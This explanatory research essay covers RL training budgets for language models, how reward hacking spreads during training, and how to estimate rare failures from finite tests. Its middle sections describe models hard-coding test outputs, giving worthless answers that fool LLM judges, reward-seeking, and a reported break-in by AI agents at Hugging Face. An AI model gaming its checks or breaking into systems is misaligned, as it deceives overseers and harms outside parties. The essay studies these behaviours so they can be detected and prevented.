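| Rollouts per problem | Extra steps | Hours | Answers generated | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 56 | 4.4 million | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
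| 16 | 535 | 134 | 10.4 million | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 98 | 11.2 million | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 174 | 20.0 million | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The fairest comparison is between the third and fourth rows. With 8% more answers and a fifth as many steps, the larger groups scored between 0.6 and 1.3 points higher and took about a quarter less time. They saved time partly because the hardware generates many answers to the same prompt more efficiently. They also wasted fewer answers, since 62% came from groups with both successes and failures, compared with 41% for groups of 16.

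NVIDIA later extended the run with large groups to 419 steps and 394 hours, which raised the scores to 63.66, 56.64 and 63.40, but nobody ran the small groups for that long.

The gains are small but consistent. Across more than 10,000 test problems, Liu and colleagues found an average advantage of 0.33 percentage points, which chance differences between problems would almost never produce. However, they report only one training run of each kind, and their test does not account for the fact that two runs with identical settings can score differently.

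Other settings changed along with the group size. The number of problems per step fell from 512 to 128, but the larger groups still raised the number of rollouts per step from 8,192 to 65,536. Liu and colleagues also raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, about 2.8 times. The larger batches and higher learning rate might have revived the model without the larger groups. Training with groups of 16 on 4,096 problems per step would test this, with the same number of rollouts and the same raised learning rate.

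Every score is for single attempts, so the experiment also does not show whether the model can now solve problems that it previously could not solve even with many attempts. On a few benchmarks neither method brought steady gains, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 rollouts may be too few for some of the harder problems.

### One group of 512 or 32 groups of 16

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. A group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, and a group of 512 has about a 40% chance. But 32 groups of 16 also contain 512 attempts in total, so together they have the same chance as long as the policy stays the same. Larger groups must therefore help in some way other than by adding attempts.

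More attempts per problem give GRPO a more precise estimate of the average reward. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues tested whether this explains the benefit of more attempts. They generated 256 attempts per problem and used all of them to calculate the advantages, but trained on a random 64. The model did about as well as with ordinary groups of 64 and worse than when it trained on all 256, so the more precise average contributed little to the benefit.

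Timing is a better explanation. In normal training, the 32 small groups for one problem come at different training steps, and the policy changes between them. If each change makes the rare solution 5% less likely, the chance of finding it at least once drops from 40% to 23%. In a group of 512, all the attempts come before the policy changes. If the group contains both common and rare solutions, a single update can strengthen both.

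The policy may get worse at a problem because of the mechanism in *BroRL*, or because of training on other problems. All the problems share one network, so an update that improves performance on one can reduce it on another, which Cheng and colleagues call interference. They trained a model on problems it could already solve in 30% to 60% of attempts, and by the end its success rate on some of them was close to zero. With the same total number of rollouts, groups of 128 rollouts per problem led to more even progress than groups of 8.

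But changes to the policy can also help. If each change makes the rare solution 5% more likely, the 32 small groups have a 70% chance of finding it, compared with 40% for the single large group. So whether large groups are better depends on whether these changes make the solution more or less likely.

With only one problem, interference from other problems disappears. Cheng and colleagues derive that for a simple policy the remaining error after t steps is then roughly

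A/(n·t) + B/t

where A and B are constants. Extra steps shrink both parts, while extra rollouts per step shrink only the first, so the budget should go to steps.

An experiment with the game Snake roughly fits this. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on one difficulty level at a time, with one group of games per update and a total of 6,144 games. Groups of 32 allowed 192 updates and groups of 512 only 12. At a moderate learning rate, the small groups did clearly better, scoring 0.90 on the easy level on a scale from −1 to 1. At a very low rate, the group sizes had similar results, and at high rates training collapsed. With four times as many games at the lowest rate, groups of 32 still beat groups of 512 on all three levels.

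### Medium-sized groups can be the worst

Very small groups can protect rare solutions too, because they often teach the model nothing. The risk comes from a group that contains both right and wrong answers, and so changes the model, but misses the rare solution. If μ is the probability of any correct answer and τ that of the rare correct one, Plyusov and colleagues show that such a group occurs with probability

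(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance of missing the rare solution. The other two remove the groups in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. With μ = 20% and τ = 2%, the probability is 29% for groups of 2, 68% for groups of 8, 52% for groups of 32 and nearly zero for groups of 512.

Plyusov and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

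| Group size | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

The single-attempt score rises steadily with group size, but the score with 256 attempts is lowest at a group size of 8. Groups of 8 and 16 are common, so group size may partly explain some of the narrowing that researchers have attributed to reward training in general. This is one sweep on one model, and it covers group sizes only up to 32. The formula describes a single problem and does not predict where the low point will be for a whole training set.

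The loss with groups of 8 is also partly avoidable. When Plyusov and colleagues reduced the weight of groups in which most answers were already correct, the model solved 70.3% of the problems in 256 attempts, about as many as with groups of 32.

### The best group size grows with the budget

*IsoCompute Playbook* is the most thorough study of how to divide a training budget. Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiments, which used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they varied the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 2,048 and the number of problems per step from 32 to 1,024. The starting model was right in 30% to 60% of attempts on the easy problem set and in at most one attempt in 16 on the hard set.

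With small groups, the average score on held-out problems rose quickly and then levelled off. Larger groups improved more slowly at first but later overtook them, so the best group size grew with the budget, measured as the number of rollouts used so far. On the easy set, the best size stopped growing at around 512, and even groups of 2,048 did no better. On the hard set, it stopped at a smaller size, and groups of 512 ended up with lower scores than smaller groups.

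The number of problems per step mattered less than the group size. On the easy set, changing the number of problems moved the score by 1.9%, while changing the group size moved it by 9.2%. On the hard set, the effects were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the group size first, then the smallest number of problems per step that keeps training stable, and using the remaining compute for more steps.

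Larger groups mainly raised the share of easy problems that the model solved in all four attempts, so it became more reliable on them. On hard problems, they mainly raised the share that it solved in at least one of four attempts.

Cheng and colleagues describe the second effect as wider coverage, but four attempts are too few to show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. If the success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 30%, the chance of solving it at least once in four attempts rises from 4% to 76%, even though the original model would almost certainly have solved it in 1,000 attempts.

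### Why larger groups stop helping

With a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups mean fewer training steps. At 32 problems per step, a million rollouts allow about 3,900 steps with groups of 8 but only 15 with groups of 2,048, which is rarely enough for the model to learn much, however good each update is.

The number of different problems also limits how much a model can learn from more attempts at each one. When Cheng and colleagues cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size stopped growing at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting, meaning the model got better at the training problems but worse at new ones.

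Another reason is that the answers in a large group teach the network much the same thing. In *SALT*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the change each answer would make to the network, in groups of 2 to 256 answers. Many of the changes pointed in nearly the same direction. Because GRPO compares answers with their group's average, the part the changes share cancels out, and the remainder grew much more slowly than the number of answers.

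On hard problems, large groups also spend most of their rollouts on problems that the model still fails every time. This is partly a consequence of giving every problem the same number of attempts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives an approximate rule for how large a group must be to get within a small fraction ε of the learning signal of an unlimited group:

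n ≈ 1 / (8·ε·p·(1 − p))

For ε = 5%, a problem the model solves half the time needs about 10 rollouts, and one it solves once in 1,000 attempts needs about 2,500. If every problem gets 512 rollouts, the first gets far more than it needs and the second gets too few.

*Where to Spend Rollouts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the same total unevenly between problems. Its method makes eight attempts at every problem, then gives each further attempt to the problem where it is most likely to add a first new success. For a problem with four successes in eight, the next four attempts have estimated chances of 50%, 23%, 11% and 6% of adding that success. For a problem with eight failures, the chances start at 10% but fall slowly, to 8% and then 7%, so this problem soon gets most of the extra attempts.

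With an average of 32 rollouts per problem, this method scored about the same as ordinary GRPO on single attempts and higher with many attempts. The largest gain was 13.3 percentage points on AIME 2025 with 1,024 attempts, which is only four questions. Still, the gain needed no extra rollouts, so the point where the best uniform group size stops growing is not a fixed limit on what more attempts can do.

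Some of the levelling off in *IsoCompute Playbook* may also come from its caps on rollouts per step. Cheng and colleagues capped the easy set at 65,536 because of hardware limits. They capped the hard set at 16,384 to leave room for more steps within the same budget, so a run with 1,024 hard problems per step could not use groups larger than 16. They also used different penalties on the two sets to keep training stable, which makes it harder to tell how much of the difference between the sets comes from difficulty alone.

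A larger study would need to increase the number of training problems and the model size along with the group size, since a fixed problem set or a fixed model alone can cause the levelling off. It would also need to allow many problems and large groups in the same step, and repeat each setting with several random seeds. To learn which budget reaches rare successes, researchers would have to test the models with thousands of attempts per problem instead of four. They could also follow individual solutions that start with a probability of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, and record whether training makes them more likely or loses them before they appear in a group.

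## When a rare loophole becomes a habit

Researchers have already followed rare behaviours through training in this way, though mostly unwanted ones. With a larger budget, a model can find flaws in the scoring as well as good solutions, much as hide-and-seek agents discovered box surfing after hundreds of millions of games. A flaw that lets a model earn reward without doing the task is a *loophole*, and exploiting it is *reward hacking*. Training reinforces an exploit like any other success, so something the model did once by accident can end up in most of its answers.

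### How one accident becomes many

One answer among thousands happens to exploit a flaw, and the checker gives it full marks. Group-based training then makes similar answers more probable, so the next batches contain slightly more of them. These earn more reward, which raises their probability again.

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step, and at first one answer in 1,000 exploits a loophole that always earns a reward. Suppose each exploit raises the loophole's probability by 1% of its current value, so the first one raises it from 0.100% to 0.101%. The probability then doubles after about 70 exploits. The first doubling takes about 195 steps, because an exploit turns up once every two to four steps. The second takes half as long, since exploits are now twice as common, and the third takes half as long as the second.

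In this simple model, the share of answers that exploit the loophole rises from 0.1% to 10% in about 390 steps. Halfway through those steps, it is still only 0.2%, which a developer could easily miss. If the share had started at 0.01%, reaching 10% would have taken about 3,900 steps, so a loophole that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to spread.

A model is also more likely to find a loophole than an equally rare solution, because the same trick may work on thousands of problems, while a proof usually solves only one. The model can stumble on the trick in any answer it gives during a run, but it can find the proof only in its few attempts at that one problem.

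### A hidden reward for one word

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a way to observe this loop with little compute. Prime Intellect, which offers hosted training for AI models, asked a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 1B, to write a story about an ancient forest. In each run, a story earned a secret reward if it contained a particular word. The prompt never mentioned the word, so the model could discover the reward only by using the word.

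Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 stories per step. The last column of the table multiplies the starting frequency by 128.

| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps until half of the stories contained it | Rewarded stories per step at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 107 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 10 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 2 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.6 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.4 |
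| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.2 |

Even "Tuesday", which has no natural place in such a story, appeared in nearly half of the stories by the end, and its share was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor", meaning that a rare hack is slow to emerge but not impossible.

The delay grows quickly as words get rarer, though. "Midnight" was five times rarer than "forgotten" and took 7 steps longer, while "copper" was five times rarer again and took another 27. "Tuesday" was only twice as rare as "copper" but took at least 55 more steps. The relation is flatter between "ocean" and "copper" but not elsewhere in the table, although Prime Intellect describes it as flatter below 1%. The delays are probably longer because a batch of 128 stories often contains no example of a word this rare. At the start, about 82% of batches would not contain "Tuesday",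 so training would have nothing to reinforce.

The starting frequencies are also rough. All six are multiples of 1 in 640, so they probably come from 640 sample stories, in which "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. A single appearance in 640 is compatible with a true frequency between about 0.004% and 0.9%, so the true starting order of the three rarest words may differ from the order in the table.

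The words also differed in how much rewarding them changed the rest of the story. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, for example as a copper key, and rewarding it changed little else. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the kind of story the model wrote. The share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Some of the delay for "Tuesday" may therefore have come from having to change the rest of the story.

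### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

In a second experiment, the hidden word was "silver", and the model also had a real task with up to nine rules, such as writing exactly five sentences and using no commas. The total reward was a weighted average of the visible score for following the rules and the hidden score for the word. Prime Intellect kept the prompt the same and changed only how the visible score worked.

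| How the visible task was scored | What happened to the visible score | Steps until half of the answers contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only for passing every check | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counted | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Credit for passing any one check | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average of all the checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

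The hidden word spread fastest when the model could not improve at the real task, either because every answer failed or because every answer already had full marks. If all answers in a group have the same visible score, any difference in their rewards comes from the hidden word.

The common version of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of rewards, strengthens this effect. Suppose one answer out of 16 contains the word, which adds 0.1 to its reward. If all 16 have the same visible score, that answer gets an advantage of 3.9, however small the bonus. If the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the answer is otherwise average, its advantage is only about 0.3.

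This can make an obvious fix backfire. When Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", "silver" spread more readily, even though it breaks the rule. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the rule made a high visible score harder to get, and the hidden reward had less competition. An instruction not to write about metals also backfired. "Silver" took off at step 41 instead of 64, perhaps because mentioning metals made the model more likely to write it. In a slightly larger model, it took off at step 53 instead of 66.

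These experiments demonstrate the mechanism well, and one run cost only 64 cents. But the company reports only one result for each setting, so smaller gaps, such as 47 versus 51 steps, may be due to chance.

### Predicting which loophole comes first

The hidden word always brought a reward, but many real loopholes bring one only some of the time. This is common when the checker is a language model, which developers use as a judge when a simple program can't compare an answer with the reference solution. Some judges will accept a lone punctuation mark, a bare claim to be correct, or an opening phrase with no argument after it. A trick like this can harm training only if the model tries it and the judge sometimes accepts it.

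Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two factors into one number, which they call *exposure*:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

A trick's exposure is the expected number of times it is rewarded per training step, measured before training starts. For example, suppose a model gives 256 answers per step and uses one trick in 2.1% of them and another in 0.6%. If the judge accepts the first trick 61% of the time and the second 90% of the time, their exposures are 3.3 and 1.4. The first should spread sooner, even though the second is more likely to work each time the model uses it.

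To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. They looked for 14 kinds of worthless answer. The original model produced only 19 cases in 174,760 answers, so they first took 2,000 of its correct answers, replaced some with worthless ones, and fine-tuned it on the result. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They changed each kind's share from one starting model to the next, so that how often the model gave that kind of answer did not depend on how often the judge accepted it.

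They then ran 36 main training runs of 300 steps with seven judges. They counted a loophole as established once the share of test answers exploiting it had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first loophole established was the one with the highest exposure. Predicting from the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the right loophole in six runs, and predicting from the model's starting frequency alone would have done so in two.

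The twelve runs started from only three fine-tuned models, so they are less independent than they look. Lyu and colleagues ran a further, more convincing test with six new starting models. They fine-tuned each on just two kinds of worthless answer, chosen so that the model used one more often and the judge accepted the other more often, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the loophole in all six runs, and each loophole took hold within the predicted range of steps. Guessing between the two would get all six right only once in 64 tries.

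They also repeated four earlier runs with one kind of worthless answer blocked, as a developer might do after discovering a loophole. Exposure correctly predicted which loophole would take hold first in three of the four. In two of the runs, they blocked the loophole that had originally taken hold, and another took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. The repairs to KataGo similarly left other weaknesses open.

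A judge's accuracy on the model's ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the model would learn to exploit it. One judge had 97.9% accuracy, and the model learned to exploit it in all three runs on hard problems. The network that judge was built from had 93.3% accuracy, yet the model exploited it in only one run out of three. The more accurate judge accepted two of the worthless answers on more than 60% of problems, a flaw that a test on ordinary answers would not reveal.

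### Why it happened only on hard problems

All 12 runs used problems that the original model solved in one or two attempts out of eight. No loophole took hold in the matching runs on easier problems, which the original model solved in five to seven attempts out of eight, even with exposures as high as 9.4.

At the start of training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of all answers on the hard problems, so a rewarded exploit stood out from its group and received an advantage of nearly 2. On the easier problems they accepted almost two thirds, and the advantage was about 0.75. To become more common, an exploit also has to be accepted more often than the group's average answer. An exploit that a judge accepts half the time meets that condition on the hard problems but not on the easier ones, where training will on balance make it rarer.

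Lyu and colleagues therefore tried a second score, which replaces the judge's acceptance rate for a trick with the average advantage the trick would earn. If f is the rate at which the judge accepts the trick and q is the rate at which it accepts the starting model's answers overall, the score is

share of answers that use the trick × (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

This score identified the same 12 first loopholes and better separated the loopholes that spread from those that did not. It also explains the one failed prediction with a blocked loophole. The judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all answers, so the trick gave almost no advantage.

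The score describes only the starting model. In several runs, a second trick later replaced the first, even though its exposure before training had been lower. Once most answers in a group use the first trick, the group's average reward approaches that trick's acceptance rate, and only a trick that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. That second trick must also stay common enough for the model to sample it. In one run, the trick with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the answers, so the first one stayed.

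### Is there a level of rarity that is safe?

In the main runs, no loophole with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. In Prime Intellect's experiment, three of the four rarest words had starting exposures between 0.2 and 0.6, yet two of those three were in half of all stories within 45 steps, and the third came close to that by step 100. These results seem to conflict on whether a loophole can be rare enough to be safe.

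Training length mostly explains the conflict. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the model had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a loophole before it took hold. At a constant 1.92 rewards per step, a model collects 576 in 300 steps, roughly the middle of that range. The figure of 1.92 therefore describes what a model could learn in 300 steps, and rarer loopholes should be able to take hold in a longer run.

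The learning rate also matters. Prime Intellect used 0.0001, a hundred times the 0.000001 used in the other experiment. Learning rates aren't exactly comparable across training setups, but a gap this large probably means that each reward changed the model far more. At its starting frequency, "ocean" would have appeared only about 26 times in 44 steps. The model could also easily add the hidden word to an otherwise good answer, whereas by giving a worthless answer to a mathematics problem it would lose the chance of solving it.

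"No rarity floor" is still too strong a conclusion, because the experiment didn't test any word with a measured frequency below 0.16%. A whole run produced 12,800 stories, so a word that appears in one story in a million would have had about a 1% chance of appearing even once. Any fixed budget therefore has a practical floor, which more attempts can lower but not remove.

Lyu and colleagues fitted a formula to the timing of the 12 first loopholes:

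steps until it takes hold ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

Halving the exposure roughly doubles the wait, as in the simple model of the loop. The original model, trained without the added worthless answers, had an exposure of at most about 0.03 for all 14 tricks together, even with a judge that accepted everything. At that level, the formula gives a wait of about 10,000 steps. As expected, three control runs without the added answers showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

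Ten thousand steps is a long but realistic run, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. The estimate is rough because it applies the formula to an exposure more than 60 times lower than any it was based on. In the six later runs, loopholes took hold in 62% to 73% of the predicted time, which would shorten the wait to around 7,000 steps. But the trick might never take hold, because a model normally gets better at the real task over thousands of steps. Hard problems then become easy, and these loopholes did not spread on easy problems. Unrelated updates could also make the trick rarer before it is first rewarded.

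### Starting frequency is not enough

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, which together produced more than 19 million answers. One version of the task let the model supply its own, weaker tests. Another accepted programs that worked only on the examples in the prompt. Deng and colleagues recorded the first training step at which at least half of the answers were hacks.

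A model with a higher rate of hacking before training did not always reach that point earlier. Models with the same starting rate also reached it at quite different times, depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem.

This is compatible with the results on exposure because the two studies addressed different questions. Lyu and colleagues compared tricks that competed within one run, so all of them had the same learning rate, problems and number of rollouts. Exposure can predict which trick will win under those shared conditions without predicting how the winner's timing would change in another kind of run. The starting rate in the programming experiments also combined behaviours with different chances of taking over. In the version with visible examples, many early "hacks" were poor programs that happened to fit the examples. Programs that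 hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer at first but eventually took over. A count of all hacks would hide this difference, whereas exposure measures each trick separately.

The order of problems had a large effect on when hacking began. Training on easy problems first, a common choice, made it start earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the difficult problems are left together at the end, where the model seldom writes a correct program that could compete with a hack. This explanation agrees with the effect of difficulty in the other two experiments.

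### More rollouts bring hacking forward

Deng and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per problem between 16 and 64 and found that hacking could become dominant in fewer steps with more rollouts. They attribute this to the greater chance of finding a rare hack.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because training usually averages over all the answers in a batch. Four times as many answers contain about four times as many hacks, but each then counts for a quarter as much. Comparing answers within a group also gives a rare hack a larger advantage when the group is larger. If every other answer fails, a single rewarded hack has an advantage of 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. Moving from 16 to 64 answers per group therefore makes the average push towards the hack at each step about twice as strong.

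By this reasoning, using four times as many answers per step would make hacking begin in about half as many steps, but after twice as many answers in total. Judging by exposure, the number of rewarded answers in a step, it would begin in a quarter of the steps, after the same total number of answers. Lyu and colleagues used 256 answers per step in every run, so their results cannot show which estimate is right. Either way, a developer who switches to larger groups without changing the number of steps may cause a rare loophole to become a habit.

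### Simulating a run before paying for it

Because so many settings matter, Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict when hacking will take over. For each problem, it keeps three probabilities: that the model writes a correct program, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws some answers from these probabilities and then updates them for all the problems, roughly according to

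new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

The factor α strengthens or weakens what the model already does on a problem. Through the term β, rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others, including problems where the model had hardly ever tried it. A loophole rewarded on a few problems can therefore become a general habit.

After being fitted to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the timing for the 4-billion-parameter model in eight setups, with a typical error of 11%. Timing varies so much between runs with identical settings that an estimate from five real runs of each setup was off by 24% when compared with another five.

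One of the eight setups lowers both average errors, which are 13% and 27% without it. It had a lower learning rate than the others, and both of its errors were exactly zero, most likely because hacking never became dominant before training ended. If that explanation is right, the setup is also further evidence that slower learning delays hacking.

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new problem orders. Real training runs with these orders went almost twice as long before hacking took over as runs with four standard orders, and the share of correct programs before that point was slightly higher. But the method needs runs in which the loophole has already spread and a way to recognise it, so it would not have predicted a loophole that nobody had noticed. It also needs a good measurement of the starting model. For the main version of the task, the researchers sampled 1,024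 answers to each of 992 problems, about a million in total, or 17 times as many as an average training run produced.

### Habits that work in many environments

Each trick so far exploited one kind of flaw. A more general habit would be to look for whatever the scoring rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A simple program that learns to drive a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of reward. A language model is seeking reward without hacking it if it considers faking its test results, decides that a grader would notice, and solves the task properly.

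*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Training in varied environments could favour a general habit of looking for whatever earns reward over tricks that each work in only one environment. Suppose a budget allows 100,000 attempts, and one attempt in 1,000 uses such a trick. If all training takes place in the environment where the trick works, it is rewarded about 100 times. If training covers 100 environments, each with its own trick, each trick is rewarded only about once. The general habit, with the same starting frequency and success rate, is still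 rewarded about 100 times in total. Varied training favours useful general skills, such as careful checking, for the same reason.

This would make a loophole's rarity depend on whether the model is looking for it. A model that never thinks about the scoring might find a particular flaw once in 100,000 attempts, while one that actively looks for flaws might find it once in ten. The second model would find the flaw 10,000 times as often from the first step, even though nobody had rewarded that exploit. Meinke sees this in the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded hacking into that company, so the behaviour must have come from a more general pursuit of reward.

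It is not yet clear how widespread the habit is. Meinke thinks current models seek reward fairly consistently. In an earlier experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reward training and taught each one that its grader and its users favoured different actions. Later versions more often chose what the grader favoured. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reward training and found no such effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the first result, but it suggests that reward training doesn't always produce the habit. The difference may be due to the amount or variety of training, or to something about the models themselves.

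### Testing the prediction on frontier models

The experiments on exposure and hidden words used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers planted the hidden rewards or worthless answers themselves. The most capable models train for longer, on far more varied tasks, and may reason about how a task is scored. Testing whether exposure still predicts which loopholes become habits in these models would require records that mostly only their developers have.

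The easiest test would use finished runs. Once a loophole has become common, the developer knows what to search for and could measure how often the starting model produced the exploit and how often the checker accepted it. The developer could do the same for known loopholes that never spread, since studying only the ones that did would prove little. This test would also cover flaws that nobody had thought of before training, which an audit in advance can't do.

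An audit of 4,000 answers, the number Lyu and colleagues used for each starting model, would almost certainly miss an exploit that appears once in a million answers. But *BroRL* used 65,536 rollouts per step, and at that rate the same exploit would appear about once every 15 steps. To measure such a rare exploit, the audit would need to sample millions of answers, or sample exploits from the trained model and calculate how probable they were under the original one.

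After that, developers could record predictions before new runs. They would need to vary the learning rate, the number of rollouts and the number of steps separately, and repeat each setting several times because the timing varies so much by chance. The loopholes should occur naturally and start at a range of frequencies, from one answer in 1,000 to one in a million. To test the effect of varied environments, they could spread the same number of attempts over one, ten or a hundred environments, then measure how often the model exploits a new flaw in an environment it has never seen.

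If the wait remains inversely proportional to exposure, a developer could estimate which loopholes a longer run is likely to bring out. The theory would fail most clearly if a loophole took hold much sooner than its exposure predicts, especially after more varied training. The model would then be finding flaws through a general habit, and developers who relied on counts of how often it had used each trick before training would underestimate the risk.

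## Can a small test show what a large budget will meet?

Tests of finished models can miss rare failures, as can audits before training. A developer may try a few thousand prompts before release, while users may send billions afterwards. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot help with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that failures nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent because people use these models so much.

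### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer tries n random queries and sees no failure. By the hit formula, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n if each query has a probability p of causing one. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a developer runs n test queries without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 queries without a failure, that bound is one in 1,000, but a rate just under it would still cause almost a million failures in a billion queries. To bring the bound down to one in a billion, the developer would need three billion queries without a failure.

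The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. The bound depends on the test queries being a random sample of what users will send, and on the developer recognising every failure.

### Counting what turned up once

A test's results also indicate how much it missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this while breaking codes in the Second World War. Their method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the share of observations whose kind appeared exactly once as the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind.

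For example, a developer might sort 1,000 test queries by topic and find 40 topics that came up only once. The chance that the next query is about a topic missing from the test is then about 40/1,000, or 4%. This is because if one of the 1,000 queries is removed at random, its topic is missing from the other 999 only if it came up once, which is true of 4% of the queries. The next user query is in almost the same position, except that it is compared with 1,000 queries instead of 999. Out of a million further queries, about 40,000 would be on topics missing from the test.

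*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for this estimate. With probability 1 − γ, its error is at most

1/n + 2.42 × √( ln(4/γ) / n )

At 95% confidence, the guarantee limits the estimate's error to 16 percentage points for 1,000 queries and half a percentage point for a million. The estimate is often more accurate than this, but the guarantee is far too loose for risks of one in a million.

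The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the topics. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted about 1,500 short recordings from wearable motion sensors. They had 14 states when they counted only the wearer's activity, and 78 when they also counted the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement. With a still finer division of such data, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. A developer must therefore decide which differences matter before saying how much a test covers. Even then, a model may handle many unfamiliar topics well.

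### Right most of the time

A test can miss failures even on the questions it contains. A model that gets a question wrong once in 30 tries will usually get it right if the test includes it only once.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much failure a single try misses. The exam has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to solve all four variants in every repeated attempt to pass a family, the same five models averaged only 85.8%.

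With four attempts at each variant, a model must give 16 correct answers to pass a family. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, models would pass only 61% of the families. They actually pass many more, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. Repeating a test is a good way to find these families, but finding rare errors takes many repetitions, because 16 correct answers in a row are still compatible with an error rate of up to 17%.

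Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so it does not measure how often models fail in everyday use. But small error rates matter when a task has many steps, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. At a 97% success rate per step, a task with 23 steps fails about half the time.

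### Forecasting from near misses

A chatbot might refuse two harmful requests in a test, even though it would answer one of them once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a trillion. Recording both as passes hides this difference. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences to forecast failures that do not occur in the test.

They call the chance that a query produces a certain behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If the behaviour is one particular answer, they can calculate this by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token, so even a probability of one in a trillion takes no sampling. The forecast then goes like this:

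1. Calculate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Turn each p into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate for each what share of all queries would score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 2 in 1,000 for the next.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share: log(share) ≈ a × score + b, where a is negative.
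5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, to forecast the highest score among n queries.

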